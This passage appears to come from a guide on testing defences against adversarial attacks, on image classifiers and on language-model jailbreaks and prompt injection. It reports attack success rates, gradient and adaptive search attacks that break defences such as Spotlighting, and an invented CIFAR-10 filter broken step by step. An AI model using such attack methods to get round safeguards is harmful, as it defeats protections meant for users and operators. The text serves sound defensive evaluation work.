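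One study measured attack success against computation on two sizes of the same model, with up to ten attempts per request. Ready-made jailbreak templates succeeded on 99% of requests with the small model and 94% with the large one, but reaching 50% success took 8.2 trillion operations on the small model and 22.8 trillion on the large one. For a gradient attack, the computation rose twentyfold, from 20 to 400 trillion operations. But the large model has 14 times as many parameters, and each step of that attack needs almost proportionally more computation. Most of the twentyfold rise therefore comes from running a bigger model, and little from greater resistance. A plot should show the number of attempts as well as the computation.

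Researchers disagree about how much credit a defence should get for making attacks take more effort. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that this could protect a system as well as making attacks fail. Nasr and colleagues don't regard a defence as truly secure if it can be broken with a day of computation on a cluster of processors. A curve of attack success against effort lets readers apply either standard. The curve can also flatten simply because the attacker has run out of ideas. Nasr and colleagues' search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 attempts, and they think several independent runs would do better than one long run.

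Different attacks can even lead to opposite conclusions about a defence. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests, safety training on one small model reduced the success rate of a prompt-rewriting attack from 98% to 75%, but raised the gradient attack's from 36% to 67%. As with images, evaluators need to combine the results of all the attacks for each request.

Somebody also has to read the outputs, because automatic judges make mistakes. In the competition, Nasr and colleagues let human judges rule on appeals when the automatic check failed. Appeals are useful, but they are unlikely to reveal undeserved successes, because attackers have no reason to report them. Testers should therefore read every claimed success and a random sample of the failures. Rando and colleagues give an example of a success that shouldn't count, in which the attacker supplies harmful text and asks the model to repeat it.

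Finally, a team should report how much the defence interferes with ordinary use. On Llama 3.3 70B, Spotlighting reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 57% to 39%, while the adaptive search still succeeded in 99% of scenarios. For a filter, the team should plot attack success against false refusals at different thresholds. Narisetty and colleagues propose also counting how often an agent asks its user for approval. Their protocol specifies what each possible result would mean, which makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away.

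### An invented filter, from claim to verdict

Suppose a team builds a filter for CIFAR-10 images. The filter smooths each image with a small network and rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels, and then an ordinary classifier labels the result. In this invented example, the system labels 91% of images correctly when there is no attack, compared with 95% for the classifier alone.

The team claims at least 60% accuracy against an attacker with white-box access and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. It bases this claim on a static test, in which the classifier was 64% accurate on adversarial images that were made against the classifier alone and then passed through the filter.

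The team now freezes the code and weights, sets aside 1,000 test images, and writes down two guesses. The first is that the rounding may block the gradient. If so, PGD will barely do better than random noise. The second is that the smoothing may remove fine noise but let broader patterns through. If so, an attack that accounts for the smoothing will find them.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD on the whole system, 100 steps | 90% |
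| The same, treating the rounding as if it did nothing on the backward pass | 31% |
| The same with 500 steps | 16% |
| The same with 1,000 steps | 16% |
| 500 steps towards each of the nine wrong labels in turn | 14% |
| The last two attacks combined for each image | 9% |

The 90% accuracy in the first row suggests that the attack is faulty, because an attack that knows the whole system should reduce accuracy below the 64% reached by the static test. The team finds that the gradient is zero, as it first guessed, and fixes this with BPDA. Going from 500 to 1,000 steps no longer lowers accuracy, so the team changes the objective. An attack with no limit on the change brings accuracy to 0%. For the attacks with a limit, a separate program confirms that every saved image stays within 8/255.

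The claim of 60% is false. The classifier alone has 0% accuracy under attack, so the filter adds at most 9 percentage points, and it lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures by 4 points. Under the usual definitions, the filter is almost fully broken.

The team then tries rounding to 8 levels. The new version gets 58% accuracy on the saved adversarial images, but those images were made to attack the 16-level version. When the team reruns the whole attack on the 8-level version, accuracy falls to 7%.

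If no attack had pushed accuracy below 62% and the diagnostic tests had found no problems, the team could have reported 62% as an upper bound on robust accuracy. That would have been a remarkable result for a system without adversarial training, and a reason to ask someone else to attack it.

### Who should do the testing

A defence's inventors know it best, but they have little to gain from breaking it. Carlini points out that someone who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it has nothing to publish, because conferences don't accept negative results. Strong attacks also take time, and nobody demands them. Carlini doesn't accuse anyone of testing badly on purpose.

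Peer review doesn't make up for this. Carlini estimated in 2020 that each of the three leading machine-learning conferences received 50 to 100 defence papers, so at least a few were likely to reach reviewers who couldn't judge the evaluation. Sabre passed review at a leading security conference despite reporting impossible figures. When Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and images of the Sabre paper, it correctly explained why two of the results were suspicious. He had pointed it to the relevant passages, so this doesn't show that it would have found the problems unaided. But conferences could cheaply run such a check before assigning reviewers.

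Independent re-tests are the better safeguard, but there are too few. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted about one re-evaluation for every ten papers proposing defences. Inventors can make re-tests much easier by releasing their code. When Athalye and colleagues re-tested the ICLR defences, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them. Releasing the trained model also helps, because re-testers can then attack the version the inventors intended. Sabre's inventors at first had no CIFAR-10 model to share, so Carlini trained one with their code. After he broke it, they replied that CIFAR-10 needed different adjustments.

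Bounties pay people who have no stake in a defence to attack it. Nasr and colleagues' competition offered $8,000 to the winner and $200 for the shortest successful input in each challenge. Participants could take over the $200 prize by submitting a shorter input, so they had a reason to keep improving attacks that already worked. An unclaimed bounty is harder to interpret, since it may mean only that few experts tried. The organisers should report how many people took part, for how long, and what they knew.

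Attackers who break a defence should show its inventors their results before publishing, as Tramèr and colleagues did with all thirteen teams, so that the inventors can look for mistakes in the attack. Later papers should cite the corrected figure. Sabre's inventors didn't mention the break of ME-Net, and they reported about 30% accuracy for adversarial training on MNIST, when the true figure is around 90%. Both made it hard for readers to see what Sabre added. Attackers should also disclose their own errors, as Zhang and colleagues did by beginning their revised re-test with a note about the bug.

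### When full testing costs too much

Limited resources are a weak reason to skip these tests for images, where Zhang and colleagues needed only 100 test pictures to refute a prominent claim. They are a more serious obstacle for language models, because a thorough test may involve many thousands of queries, paid human attackers and hours of reading.

Teams can avoid some of the computation, and should start with small attacks and run larger ones only if the defence holds. A small attack is enough to refute a defence if it succeeds, but its failure is only weak evidence that the defence works. On one graphics processor, Ehghaghi and colleagues' simpler attacks took about an hour or less for 200 harmful requests and one small model, and their gradient attack took 3 to 10 hours. That gradient attack ran for at most ten steps with 128 candidates each, or 1,280 in total, whereas the standard version,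 according to Nasr and colleagues, uses 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000.

Another way to save money is to attack fewer cases, as He and colleagues did with 40, taken equally from the four parts of AgentDojo. If a team picks 40 cases at random and an attacker succeeds in none, the highest success rate p that is still compatible with this at the 95% level satisfies

(1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.05,  so p ≈ 7%.

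With 400 cases, the limit would be about 0.7%. Both limits apply only to that attacker with that number of attempts, and a larger sample doesn't make a weak attack stronger. When money is short, it is usually better to run a strong attack on 40 cases than a weak one on 400.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) is a good model for reporting gaps in an evaluation. Every figure in it was measured against an attacker who knows the defence, and it identifies the one defence for which the budget didn't allow an adaptive attack. Readers then know which result is missing and don't mistake a static test for a substitute.

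A small team could credibly write, for example: "On one open model, an attacker who knew the full design and had 200 attempts per case succeeded in none of 40 randomly chosen cases. The agent completed 70% of ordinary tasks, compared with 72% without the defence." The team should publish the code and every attempted attack alongside this claim, and avoid words such as "secure" and "robust". A claim this limited also needs reviewers who will accept a narrow threat model. A team without the resources to run any adaptive attack can still publish its idea, provided it says that nobody has yet tested the defence properly.
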